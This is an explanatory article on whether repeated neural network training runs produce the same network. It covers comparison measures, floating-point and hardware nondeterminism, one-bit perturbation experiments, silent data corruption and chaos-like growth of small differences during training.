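# Do Diverging Training Runs Produce the Same Network? Sensitivity and Convergence in Neural Network Training

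## What do we compare when we ask whether two training runs came out the same?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error on a few examples, until the error is low overall. Training the same network twice rarely produces the same weights, because the procedure involves random choices and processors round their arithmetic. How different the two results are depends on what we compare.

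Two training runs can produce networks that have nearly the same accuracy but give different answers on many inputs. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows and trained again with everything else identical. The first network classified 90.0% of the test photographs correctly, and the second 90.12%. When they made many such one-bit changes and compared the resulting networks in pairs, two networks gave different answers on 10.6% of the photographs on average, nearly the same as the 10.7% for networks that started from entirely different random weights.

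### Training as a repeated step

In each step, the computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates the loss (a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are), and works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little the other way. Many optimizers, the rules that govern this movement, also keep a memory of earlier steps. With the common method called momentum, for example, the update is

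vₜ₊₁ = 0.9 vₜ + gₜ
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η vₜ₊₁

where θ is the list of all weights, g the gradient, η the step size and v the running memory of past gradients. The weights alone do not determine what happens next, since two networks with equal weights and different v will part at the following step. The full state is therefore the pair s = (θ, v), and training applies one map F to it again and again:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, ξₜ₊₁)

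The symbol ξ stands for everything random in that step. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to describe how the weights change in training. The sequence of states is the run's trajectory. If an experimenter holds every ξ fixed, the starting state determines the whole trajectory, and any difference between two finished networks must come from a difference the experimenter introduced.

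In ordinary practice several things vary from run to run:

- the starting weights, which the computer draws at random;
- the order of the training data;
- augmentation, meaning random alterations of the examples, such as cropping or mirroring a photograph;
- dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training;
- hardware nondeterminism, the tiny differences in computed results that arise when processors do the same arithmetic in a different order.

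A seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, fixes the first four but not the last, hardware nondeterminism. Summers and Dinneen could only switch it off, which reduced training speed by about 15%. The training recipe is everything else that defines the procedure (data, architecture, optimizer and settings). A training run is one complete execution of a recipe.

### From weights to behaviour

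The most detailed comparison is between the weights themselves. A common measure is the L² distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. This distance is zero only if the weights are identical, but a large distance does not necessarily mean that the networks behave differently, because different weights can compute the same function.

Suppose a toy network has two hidden neurons. The first multiplies the input by 2, replaces a negative result with zero, and passes the rest on with weight 3. The second does the same with weights −1 and 5. The network adds the two contributions, so an input of 1 gives 6 and an input of −1 gives 5. Swapping the two neurons leaves every output unchanged, because the sum does not depend on their order. But the swap changes the list of weights from (2, 3, −1, 5) to (−1, 5, 2, 3). The distance between these lists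 is about 5.1, which is large given that, as a vector, each list has length about 6.2. The neurons in a layer of ten can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

Distance also leaves out the direction from one network to the other. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, measured the distance between two trained image classifiers after reordering the second one's neurons to match the first's. They then moved the first classifier that same distance in a random direction, and its accuracy barely changed along the way. When they moved it five times as far, accuracy held for a short stretch and then fell sharply.

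The loss barrier is a way of looking at what lies between two networks. Blend their weights in the proportion α to 1 − α, and measure the loss L of the blend for every α from 0 to 1. The barrier is the largest rise above the level one would expect from the two ends:

B(θ, θ′) = max over α of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

Suppose the two networks have losses of 0.20 and 0.30, and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.95. The expected level at halfway is 0.25, so the rise is 0.70. If no other blend rises further above its own expected level, the barrier is 0.70. At every point, Kiss and colleagues instead subtract the average of the two networks' losses, which gives the same result when those losses are equal.

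Researchers usually take a barrier near zero as a sign that both networks lie in one basin, a connected region of low loss. A high barrier is harder to interpret, because two networks that compute exactly the same function can have a high barrier between them. Halfway between the two orderings of the toy network, for example, both neurons have weights 0.5 and 4, and the outputs for 1 and −1 are 4 and 0 instead of 6 and 5. For this reason, researchers often search for the best-matching order of neurons before they measure the barrier. They also can't infer the barrier from the distance between the networks. Kwok and colleagues found that the two rose together in their image classifiers but had little or no correlation in language models they had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task).

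A third comparison concerns internal representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce in the network's hidden layers. The usual measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). One feeds the same N inputs to both networks and builds, for each network, an N-by-N table S of how similar every pair of inputs looks in a chosen layer. After centering both tables, one compares them entry by entry:

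CKA = ⟨S, S′⟩ / √(⟨S, S⟩ ⟨S′, S′⟩)

where ⟨S, S′⟩ means the sum of the products of matching entries. A value of 1 means equivalent representations. Reordering the neurons leaves the tables unchanged, so CKA avoids the trouble that the toy network makes for weight distance. Kwok and colleagues use a version that converts the result to an angle, and by that measure even pairs of networks with no loss barrier between them had somewhat different representations.

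Two networks with similar outputs may also have quite different representations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures. If the outputs clearly differ, though, the representations must differ in at least one layer, unless the difference arises entirely in the final classification layer.

The simplest way to compare outputs is to measure disagreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers. The networks' accuracies limit it only loosely. Two networks that are each wrong on 10 inputs out of 100 disagree on none if they give the same wrong answers on the same inputs, and on 20 if they are wrong on entirely different inputs. For error rates e and e′, disagreement can range from |e − e′| to e + e′ (or 100%, if that is smaller). Summers and Dinneen's one-bit networks disagreed on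 10.6% of inputs, near the middle of their range.

Some agreement also arises by chance, especially when there are few possible answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the chance rate. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) used kappa to compare small language models from the openly available Pythia family, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds of the same size, apart from two outlying runs among the fifty. But on two of those tests, kappa between runs levelled off at only about 0.5, and the accuracy scores hid most of this disagreement.

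Disagreement counts only each network's top answer, while most networks give a probability for every possible answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares these probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

The divergence is zero when p and q are equal, and it generally changes if we swap them. If one network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives 60% and 40%, they agree on the answer, but the divergence is 0.33 bits. If one gives 51% and 49%, and the other gives 49% and 51%, they disagree, but the divergence is about 0.001 bits. So we should expect the two measures to rank pairs of networks differently.

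*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough scale for comparing language models' predictions. The divergence was around 0.1 bits per byte of text between Pythia models that differed only in seed, compared with 0.15 to 1.7 between models of different sizes. The paper also followed single runs late in training, where the predictions changed much more slowly than the weights. The squared distance that the weights travelled grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk, while the divergence grew roughly as the 0.2 power of that number. Over ten times as many steps, the squared distance grows about tenfold and the divergence by a factor of about 1.6.

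Average accuracy and average loss are the coarsest measures and the ones people most often report. They compare each network with the right answers, and so compare the networks with each other only indirectly. Two runs can both improve while becoming less alike. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked the KL divergence between Pythia runs and found that it rose sharply between about step 256 and step 2,000, even though each run's loss was falling throughout.

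All the measures of representations and outputs depend on the choice of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues note that networks may agree because the inputs are easy, and unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences. The last comparison is therefore of behaviour under distribution shift, where the test inputs differ in kind from the training inputs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a language model to speech recognition with six different seeds. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the six runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and a seed's error rate on LibriSpeech did not predict its error rate on Common Voice.

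### Sensitivity and spread

Sensitivity and spread are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is how much a small change at one point in training alters what comes later. Spread is how much the outcomes of repeated runs of the same recipe vary on a stated measure. Training can be highly sensitive and still have a narrow spread. Similarly, nobody can predict a single coin toss, but the share of heads in 10,000 tosses has about a 95% chance of falling between 49% and 51%.

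Two training runs can disagree on individual examples and still have nearly the same overall accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times, varying only the seed. One test photograph was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs, yet accuracy on the full test set had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points. Even that overstates the real differences between runs. When Jordan split the test set in two, the runs in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by just 0.02 points, so most of the variation in accuracy came from which photographs happened to be in the test set. Jordan did find larger genuine differences when training was short or unstable, and under distribution shift.

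The opposite combination is also possible. If you drop marbles into an egg box from random positions, a slight nudge will rarely change which cup a marble ends up in, but the marbles will still be spread across all the cups.

The spread between runs of the same recipe also depends on the measure, and sometimes accuracy varies more than other measures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a model to reason in Greek three times, using a different seed each time. All three models kept to Greek, and each model's reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. But their accuracy varied so much that the researchers dropped five conclusions they had already written down. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, though an estimate from three runs is very uncertain.

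### Path dependence

Training has high path dependence if details of the training process, such as the order in which the network learned its features, greatly affect how the finished model behaves, including on unfamiliar inputs. It has low path dependence if those details make little difference.

The terms matter to people who worry about learned objectives. A learned objective is the goal, if any, that a trained system's behaviour pursues, and it may differ from the one its developers trained it on. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that with low path dependence, laboratories that follow similar recipes should get systems with similar goals, so what one laboratory learns about its system would carry over to the others. With high path dependence, a rerun might turn out differently, but a check or correction made early in training would be more likely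 to hold to the end. The essay treats variation between seeds and sensitivity to small changes in the recipe as separate properties and suggests, without claiming proof, that the two go together. One reader replied that low path dependence would be very hard to establish for any training process, because it would require showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs.

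## How small a change is enough to produce a different network?

Changing the last bit of one weight is enough to produce a different network, at least if the network has a hidden layer and trains long enough. Hardware nondeterminism also introduces tiny changes, so two runs with the same recipe and seed often end with different weights.

### Why the same sum can give two answers

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round away the rest. Since every addition rounds its result, the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8 rounds to 101.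 Similarly, in the 32-bit format common in training, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 gives 16,777,216 from left to right, but 16,777,218 if the two ones are added first.

Training consists largely of long sums. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work, split each sum into parts, calculate the parts at the same time and then combine them. Often each part adds its result to a running total as soon as it is ready (an atomic addition), so the order of addition depends on which part finishes first. *DASH* (2026), which presents a faster way to make these calculations repeatable, includes a test that ran the same gradient calculation ten times for attention, the component that lets a language model relate the words of a text to each other. The largest deviations between repeats were around 0.0001 with ordinary GPU programs, while deterministic programs gave bit-for-bit identical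 results.

The order can also change for less random reasons. Software libraries offer several algorithms for the same operation, and *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports about ten for one common type of layer in a single library. Some software picks among them by timing them, so the choice can differ between runs. The number of GPUs also affects the order, because it determines where the sums split. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) divided an eight-billion-weight language model among four GPUs instead of two, and some of its top predictions for the next word changed before any training had taken place. The number of changed predictions was 18 times higher with a 4-bit number format than with the usual 16-bit one, so the industry's move to formats with fewer bits makes this problem worse. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*,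 found that even a finished model's probabilities for the next word shift with the other prompts that the GPU is processing at the same time.

*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the order in which numbers are added. The researchers trained ten small networks on Google's TPUs, chips that always carry out a given calculation in the same order, and put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs into a single batch. The networks differed only in the order of the photographs, which makes no mathematical difference because the gradient is a sum over the same examples. The trained networks still gave different answers on some test photographs.

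The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different GPUs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) compared the numbers that several GPU types generated from the same seed. The numbers matched for lists of up to 40,960, but at 40,961 an older GPU generated different ones.

### What repeatable training costs

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where a calculation gives the same bits every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same bits on different hardware. Reproducibility is much harder to achieve because chips differ in more than the order in which they add numbers. For example, some chips calculate a × b + c in one instruction and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding.

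Some networks used to take much longer to run deterministically. Zhuang and colleagues tested ten well-known image classifiers and found that deterministic mode took from 1% more GPU time than normal to about double. On an older GPU, a small network with unusually large filters took 7.46 times as long. Deterministic mode is slower because it rules out many of the fastest programs.

Deterministic training now causes less of a slowdown for large language models. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the deterministic modes of two widely used attention programs, FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, take 24% and 19% longer than their normal modes. It also presents a deterministic alternative that keeps the time for a full training step of a one-billion-weight model within 0.5% of normal. DeepSeek built deterministic programs for the whole training process of its V4 models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026)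 describes the slowdown as minimal without giving a figure. So a frontier developer can now repeat a training run bit for bit on its own hardware with little slowdown.

Reproducing a training run exactly on other hardware still takes longer. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay any training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same bits. They fixed the order of every sum, banned the combined multiply-and-add instruction and replaced the chips' random number generators with one that works identically everywhere. Rhyner and colleagues report that this took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training.

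Rhyner and colleagues instead avoided rounding until the sum was complete. In the three-digit example, a computer that kept a fourth digit while adding would reach 100.8 in either order and round it to 101. Numbers in a 4-bit format have so few digits that the standard 32-bit running total was wide enough for 99.2% of the results in their measurements. Their program checks whether each result is certain to be exact and recalculates it more carefully if not. They trained the eight-billion-weight model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got identical weights. Each step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training for larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer for smaller ones.

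### Varying one source of randomness at a time

Deterministic training also lets researchers test which kinds of randomness matter. Summers and Dinneen used separate random seeds for the starting weights, the data order and the data augmentation. To test each one, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that seed, with the hardware in deterministic mode. To test hardware nondeterminism, they fixed all the seeds and switched deterministic mode off. Each network was a 14-layer ResNet, a standard type of image classifier, trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10.

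One might expect new starting weights to matter far more than rounding errors. In a single operation that the researchers checked, hardware nondeterminism changed the output by only 0.003%. But its effect on the finished networks was about as large as that of any other source:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement between pairs | Accuracy gain from averaging two networks (points) |
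|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| Hardware nondeterminism | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| Data order and hardware | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.80 |
| Data order, augmentation and hardware | 0.22 | 10.7% | 1.84 |
| All four sources | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.82 |

The standard deviations have a margin of error of 0.01 to 0.02 points, so most of the differences in that column mean little. The last column shows the gain in accuracy from averaging two networks' predictions. Two identical networks would gain nothing, so a gain of 1.8 points means the two often make different mistakes. The researchers also used CKA to compare the networks' internal representations, and again found differences of similar size whichever source they varied.

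Any one source seems to be enough to produce nearly all the variation that the recipe allows. Varying all four together gave a standard deviation of 0.26 points. If each contributed independently, their variances would add, and the standard deviation would be about 0.47 points.

This makes it misleading to ask what share of the variation each source causes. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), for example, compared image classifiers trained with fixed seeds and with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy with fixed seeds was 74% of that with different seeds, and the paper concluded that GPU nondeterminism dominates the variation. But varying only the starting weights, with GPU nondeterminism switched off, might have produced a similarly high percentage.

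### Changing a single bit

To explain why the sources have such similar effects, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. It was the one-bit change described earlier, which might move a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They ran the hardware in deterministic mode.

In the first test of a one-bit change, the two networks separated within a few epochs. Their accuracies were 25.74% and 25.56% after one epoch, 33.45% and 31.12% after two, and 41.27% and 30.85% after three. By the end of training the gap in accuracy had almost closed, but the networks still gave different answers. Over 100 runs, each with its own one-bit change, the variation was nearly the same as for the other sources (last row of the table).

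This explains the rest of the table quite well. Shuffling the data, cropping the photographs differently or adding numbers in another order all change at least one weight by at least one bit early in training. Each should therefore cause at least as much variation as the one-bit change, which already causes almost all of the variation.

The researchers also ran a control with a linear model, which has no hidden layer and only adds up weighted pixel values for each category. Its loss surface is shaped like a single bowl, so training leads to the lowest loss from any starting point if the step size is suitable. A one-bit change altered none of this model's test predictions, and the weights stayed extremely close to those of the unchanged run throughout training. This also rules out a hidden flaw in the deterministic set-up as the cause of the other results.

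Linear models can differ after training even though they are not very sensitive to small changes. Pairs of them disagreed on 5.5% of the photographs when all sources of randomness varied, but on only 0.5% when just the starting weights varied. Most of the disagreement presumably came from the data order and the augmentation, which keep pushing the weights in slightly different directions until training ends. The linear model doesn't amplify these differences the way deeper networks do.

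Adding one hidden layer was enough to change the result. When every neuron in that layer received the whole photograph, a one-bit change led to 23.4% disagreement, close to the 24.2% from new starting weights. When the layer was convolutional, applying the same small filters across the photograph, the figures were 6.4% and 12.5%. One bit also had about half the effect of new starting weights in a network that learned to read handwritten digits, an easy task on which it was more than 99% accurate. A one-bit change therefore does not always have about as much effect as new starting weights, though it did in most of the networks the researchers tried.

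One of the larger networks was an 18-layer model trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Its average accuracy was 71.9%. One-bit changes led to 20.6% disagreement, compared with 20.7% when all sources varied. For a small language model trained on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the corresponding figures were 17.7% and 17.4%. This model was a recurrent network, an older design than the ones behind today's chatbots.

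Summers and Dinneen then tried to make training less sensitive, mostly without success. Changing the step size, momentum or optimizer didn't reduce the variation between runs, and neither did capping the size of the gradients. Delaying the randomness until 50 epochs into training hardly helped. Averaging predictions did help. In one version, they saved five copies of the network during a single run and averaged their predictions across the copies and across shifted and mirrored versions of each test photograph. This reduced disagreement between runs from 10.7% to 4.6%. But averaging only smooths the outputs, and the individual networks remain as sensitive to tiny changes as before.

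### How much depends on the length of training

Jordan repeated these experiments and found that varying a single source of randomness changes accuracy as much as varying all of them only if training is long enough. He gave the starting weights, data order and augmentation separate seeds, as Summers and Dinneen had, and trained 4,000 CIFAR-10 networks for each combination. When training lasted one epoch, varying all three sources gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 1.33 points, and varying a single source gave 25% to 40% less variation. At four epochs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 for all three. At 64 epochs the figures were 0.158 and 0.160, a difference too small to distinguish from chance even with so many runs.

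He saw the same pattern when he multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training. In short runs, this led to 7.0% to 7.5% disagreement, compared with about 8.5% for entirely different seeds. In runs of 128 epochs, the figures were 5.14% and 5.19%, respectively. Changing only the first batch of data, or only the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

His change to the weight was roughly ten thousand times larger than a one-bit change, but still tiny compared with changes that have little effect on a finished network. Engineers routinely round all the weights of a trained model by more than 0.1% to save memory, and the model usually stays as accurate as before. So a change too small to noticeably affect a finished network can have a large effect if it is made before training.

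The two sets of results are compatible, because the shortest training that Summers and Dinneen tried was 50 epochs, and in Jordan's experiments a single source of randomness already had nearly its full effect at 32. A small change apparently needs time to grow. If training stops early, two runs that began almost identically are still somewhat more alike than two that began from different weights. These experiments on small photographs don't show whether that time should be counted in steps or epochs. The difference matters for large language models, which often see most of their training text only once and so train for many steps but few epochs.

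### How much the tools contribute

Zhuang and colleagues tested more hardware and larger networks. They compared runs that differed only in their seeds with runs that differed only in their tools, meaning the hardware and software libraries. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, changing only the seeds led to 14.89% disagreement, and changing only the tools led to 14.68%. In most other comparisons, the seeds had a somewhat larger effect than the tools. Varying both had little or no more effect than varying one, as in Summers and Dinneen's experiments.

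On TPUs, runs with identical seeds gave identical accuracy. But when the seeds varied, as they do in ordinary practice, pairs of TPU runs disagreed only somewhat less than pairs of GPU runs, and their accuracy varied about as much. Zhuang and colleagues concluded that it is hardly worth controlling one kind of randomness without controlling all of them.

The design of the network sometimes mattered more. In a small network, adding batch normalization, a common step that rescales the signals between layers, reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.86 to 0.30 points.

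They also found that accuracy varied more between runs for some groups than it did overall. In a classifier of celebrity photographs, accuracy on older people varied up to 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy. Some of this extra variation is expected, because accuracy measured on fewer photographs varies more by chance. Older people made up about 22% of the training photographs, and if their share of the test set was similar, chance alone would roughly double the variation.

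Runs with the same seed can also differ in how long they take to learn. Mattson and colleagues trained a Go-playing program to a fixed standard several times with the same seed, and the number of epochs it needed varied considerably.

### When the hardware makes real mistakes

Rounding differences are normal in processors, but sometimes a damaged or worn chip calculates something wrongly and reports no error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and large training runs encounter it regularly. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

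In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same language model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. They used deterministic software, so any difference had to come from the faults. The training loss looked nearly identical on every machine, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy one. One faulty machine made no errors for the first 450 steps and then drifted quickly.

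The size of the errors had surprisingly little effect on this drift. In the worst step on each machine, the gradient error ranged from about 10⁻¹³% to 5.1% of the gradient's length, yet the weights drifted at similar rates on most machines. As with one-bit changes, a fault starts the separation, and the training process then determines how fast it grows.

The researchers also fine-tuned an existing language model, Mistral-7B, to answer multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, most machines that made errors produced models that disagreed with the healthy machine's model on about 5% of the answers. Changing only the data order on a healthy machine led to 6.7% disagreement, so in most cases a faulty machine changed the outcome no more than changing the data order did. On one faulty machine, however, the loss suddenly jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model got every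 question in the set wrong. The loss also jumped on two other machines, but earlier in training, and those models recovered.

The effect of a flipped bit seems to depend heavily on which bit it is. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits while training small language models. Flipping a number's sign or any of its significant digits had no noticeable effect on the loss after 1,000 steps. Flipping the higher bits of its exponent, which can change the number by an enormous factor, raised the loss or produced invalid values that ruined the run. When they tried sign and exponent flips in different parts of the calculation, the loss mostly stayed close to normal, but the weights ended up different every time. The faults were much more frequent than in real data centres and affected only one GPU, so the results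 are better evidence of which errors are dangerous than of how often they do damage.

Altenbernd and colleagues also built a detector for harmful updates and found that repeating the last step after an alarm largely prevented the damage. But such a detector does not flag faults that look harmless, and those are enough to produce different weights.

### What determinism does and doesn't achieve

Determinism makes a training run repeatable. If the loss jumps at some step, engineers can replay that step and look for the cause, which is one reason *DeepSeek-V4* gives for using determinism. Cloud providers can find faulty machines by running a short training job and comparing the results with known correct values. If runs are also reproducible across hardware, outsiders can check that a published model came from the stated data. Donaghy and colleagues want to let volunteers check individual steps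 that together cover the whole run, which would make it much harder to hide a backdoor in the training.

But the training recipe remains as sensitive to small changes as before. Deterministic software doesn't guarantee the same network from a starting state that differs by one bit, and the one-bit experiments all ran in deterministic mode. Exact arithmetic of the kind Rhyner and colleagues use removes some disturbances, such as those from changing the number of GPUs, but it can't remove the ones developers introduce on purpose. If they correct a few documents in the training data or adjust a setting slightly, the new run will still start to diverge from the old one.

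There is also nothing special about the network that a deterministic run produces. With the deterministic method in *FoldAttention*, a language model reached a loss of 3.946 on held-out text, while other programs, some of them nondeterministic, gave losses between 3.939 and 3.951. Repeating the deterministic run would give the same network every time, so developers still have to change the seed and train again to measure how much the results vary.

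## Why do small differences grow during training, and is it chaos?

Small differences grow when the loss surface curves in certain ways. Plain gradient descent, without momentum, updates the weights by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size, which engineers usually call the learning rate. Now imagine a second run on the same data whose weights differ by a tiny amount δₜ. Its gradient differs by about Hδₜ, where H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss surface curves in every direction. Subtracting one update from the other gives

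δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH) δₜ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Whether a small difference grows therefore depends on the learning rate and the curvature. (Optimizers with a memory, such as Adam, can also carry a difference forward in that memory.)

### Growth in one dimension

With a single weight, H is just a number h, and each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. For η = 0.1:

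| Curvature h | Shape of the loss | Factor per step | Effect on a small difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | gentle valley | 0.5 | halves |
| −1 | ridge | 1.1 | grows by 10% |
| 25 | steep valley | −1.5 | grows by 50% and changes sign |

In the gentle valley, both runs approach the same lowest point, so they get closer. On the ridge, the run further from the top is on a steeper slope and pulls away. In the steep valley, each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up on the opposite side, so the gap between the runs grows. Differences therefore grow when the curvature is below 0, as on the ridge, or above 2/η, which is 20 here, as in the steep valley. In a network with many weights, the same rule applies along each of the Hessian's eigenvectors, the directions in which the curvature acts as a single number.

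A difference that grows by a constant factor each step quickly becomes large. At a factor of 1.1 per step, a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches size 1 in about 242 steps, and at 1.5 in about 57. The initial size matters little, since a difference a thousand times smaller needs only about 73 more steps at the slower rate. This fits Jordan's finding that a tiny change has nearly the same effect as a new seed, but only if training lasts long enough.

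Curvature also explains why small changes fade in linear models. With the usual losses, a linear model's loss surface is convex, so its curvature is never negative. If the learning rate η is also low enough that every curvature stays below 2/η, no step can enlarge a difference, and most steps shrink it. That is why the one-bit change had no effect on the predictions of Summers and Dinneen's linear model.

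A hidden layer can create a ridge in the loss. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and has to learn to return the input unchanged. Its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Where both weights are zero, the curvature is −1 in the direction that raises both weights equally. With η = 0.1, the distance between a run that starts at (10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁰) and one that starts at (−10⁻¹⁰, −10⁻¹⁰) at first grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. The first run ends at (1, 1) and the second at (−1, −1). Both networks return the input unchanged, although their weights are about 2.8 apart. The distance stops growing because both runs have reached a valley, where no direction has negative curvature.

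### Averaging growth over many steps

The curvature changes as the weights move, so researchers summarize growth over many steps with the Lyapunov exponent:

λ = lim (t → ∞) of (1/t) ln( ‖δₜ‖ / ‖δ₀‖ )

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the difference, and the starting difference δ₀ must be extremely small. If the difference is multiplied by 1.1 at every step, the exponent is ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095, and if it is halved, the exponent is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. Differences grow exponentially when the exponent is positive and may still grow, but more slowly, when it is zero. A network has one exponent per weight, but the largest usually determines whether differences grow, because almost every small difference has some component in the fastest-growing direction. Training runs are finite, so experiments can only measure finite-time exponents, which are calculated over a limited number of steps.

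Differences can shrink overall even if they grow at many individual steps. If steps alternately multiply the difference by 1.5 and 0.5, every pair of steps multiplies it by 0.75, and the exponent is −0.14. With many weights, the direction of growth can also change, so that one step shrinks what the previous step stretched. High curvature at one moment therefore does not show that differences keep growing.

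### The edge of stability

In a simple bowl-shaped valley with curvature above 2/η, gradient descent swings from side to side with ever larger steps. Even when training succeeds, the largest curvature of a network's loss (the sharpness) often rises to about 2/η and stays near that value for the rest of training, a regime known as the edge of stability.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, an image classifier trained with η = 0.01, so the limit on sharpness was 200. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss went up. But the sharpness soon fell below 200 again, the swings died down, and the cycle repeated.

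The swings themselves lower the sharpness. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the valley floor w̄, along the sharpest direction u. If S is the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary gradient on the valley floor. The second term sends the weights back across the valley and changes sign from one side to the other. The last term points towards higher sharpness, so gradient descent, which moves against it, lowers the sharpness. Because x² is positive on both sides, this effect adds up while the swings largely cancel. Large swings therefore push the weights into a flatter part of the valley, where the swings shrink. Nobody has yet fully explained why the sharpness tends to rise.

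Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured how fast small differences grow at the edge of stability. He trained a very small transformer on artificial sequences, using all the data at every step. In 26 runs, the sharpness was 5% to 14% above 2/η. If the sharpest direction had stayed the same, differences along it would have grown by 21% to 64% every two steps. The largest growth he measured was 1.9% every two steps, and some runs had essentially none. Several directions were above the 2/η limit at once, and the sharpest direction at each step was nearly at right angles to the previous one. Even at the largest measured growth rate, a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 2,450 steps to reach 1. Farid describes these dynamics as neutral or weakly chaotic.

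### Attempts to measure chaos in training

In an early study, *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* (2022), Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf calculated the full Hessian at every training step. This takes so much computation that they used only small networks, one with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons and one convolutional. They trained the networks to recognize handwritten digits (USPS) or items of clothing (FashionMNIST).

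The finite-time exponents started above zero and fell towards zero during training. The curvature rarely exceeded 2/η, so almost all of the growth came from directions of negative curvature. When the researchers blocked all movement along the growing directions, the networks learned much less, and they concluded that training requires chaos. But blocking a direction also stops the network from making progress along it, so the experiment does not show that the sensitivity itself is useful.

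Herrmann and colleagues also trained a network from two sets of starting weights a distance of 0.1 apart. The distance between the two runs kept growing after accuracy had stopped improving, and in the main experiment it reached about 1, compared with about 6.4 between two unrelated starting points. This late growth matched √(αt² + βt), which combines a steady drift with a random walk and isn't exponential. The researchers couldn't train for long enough to see whether the growth would ever stop.

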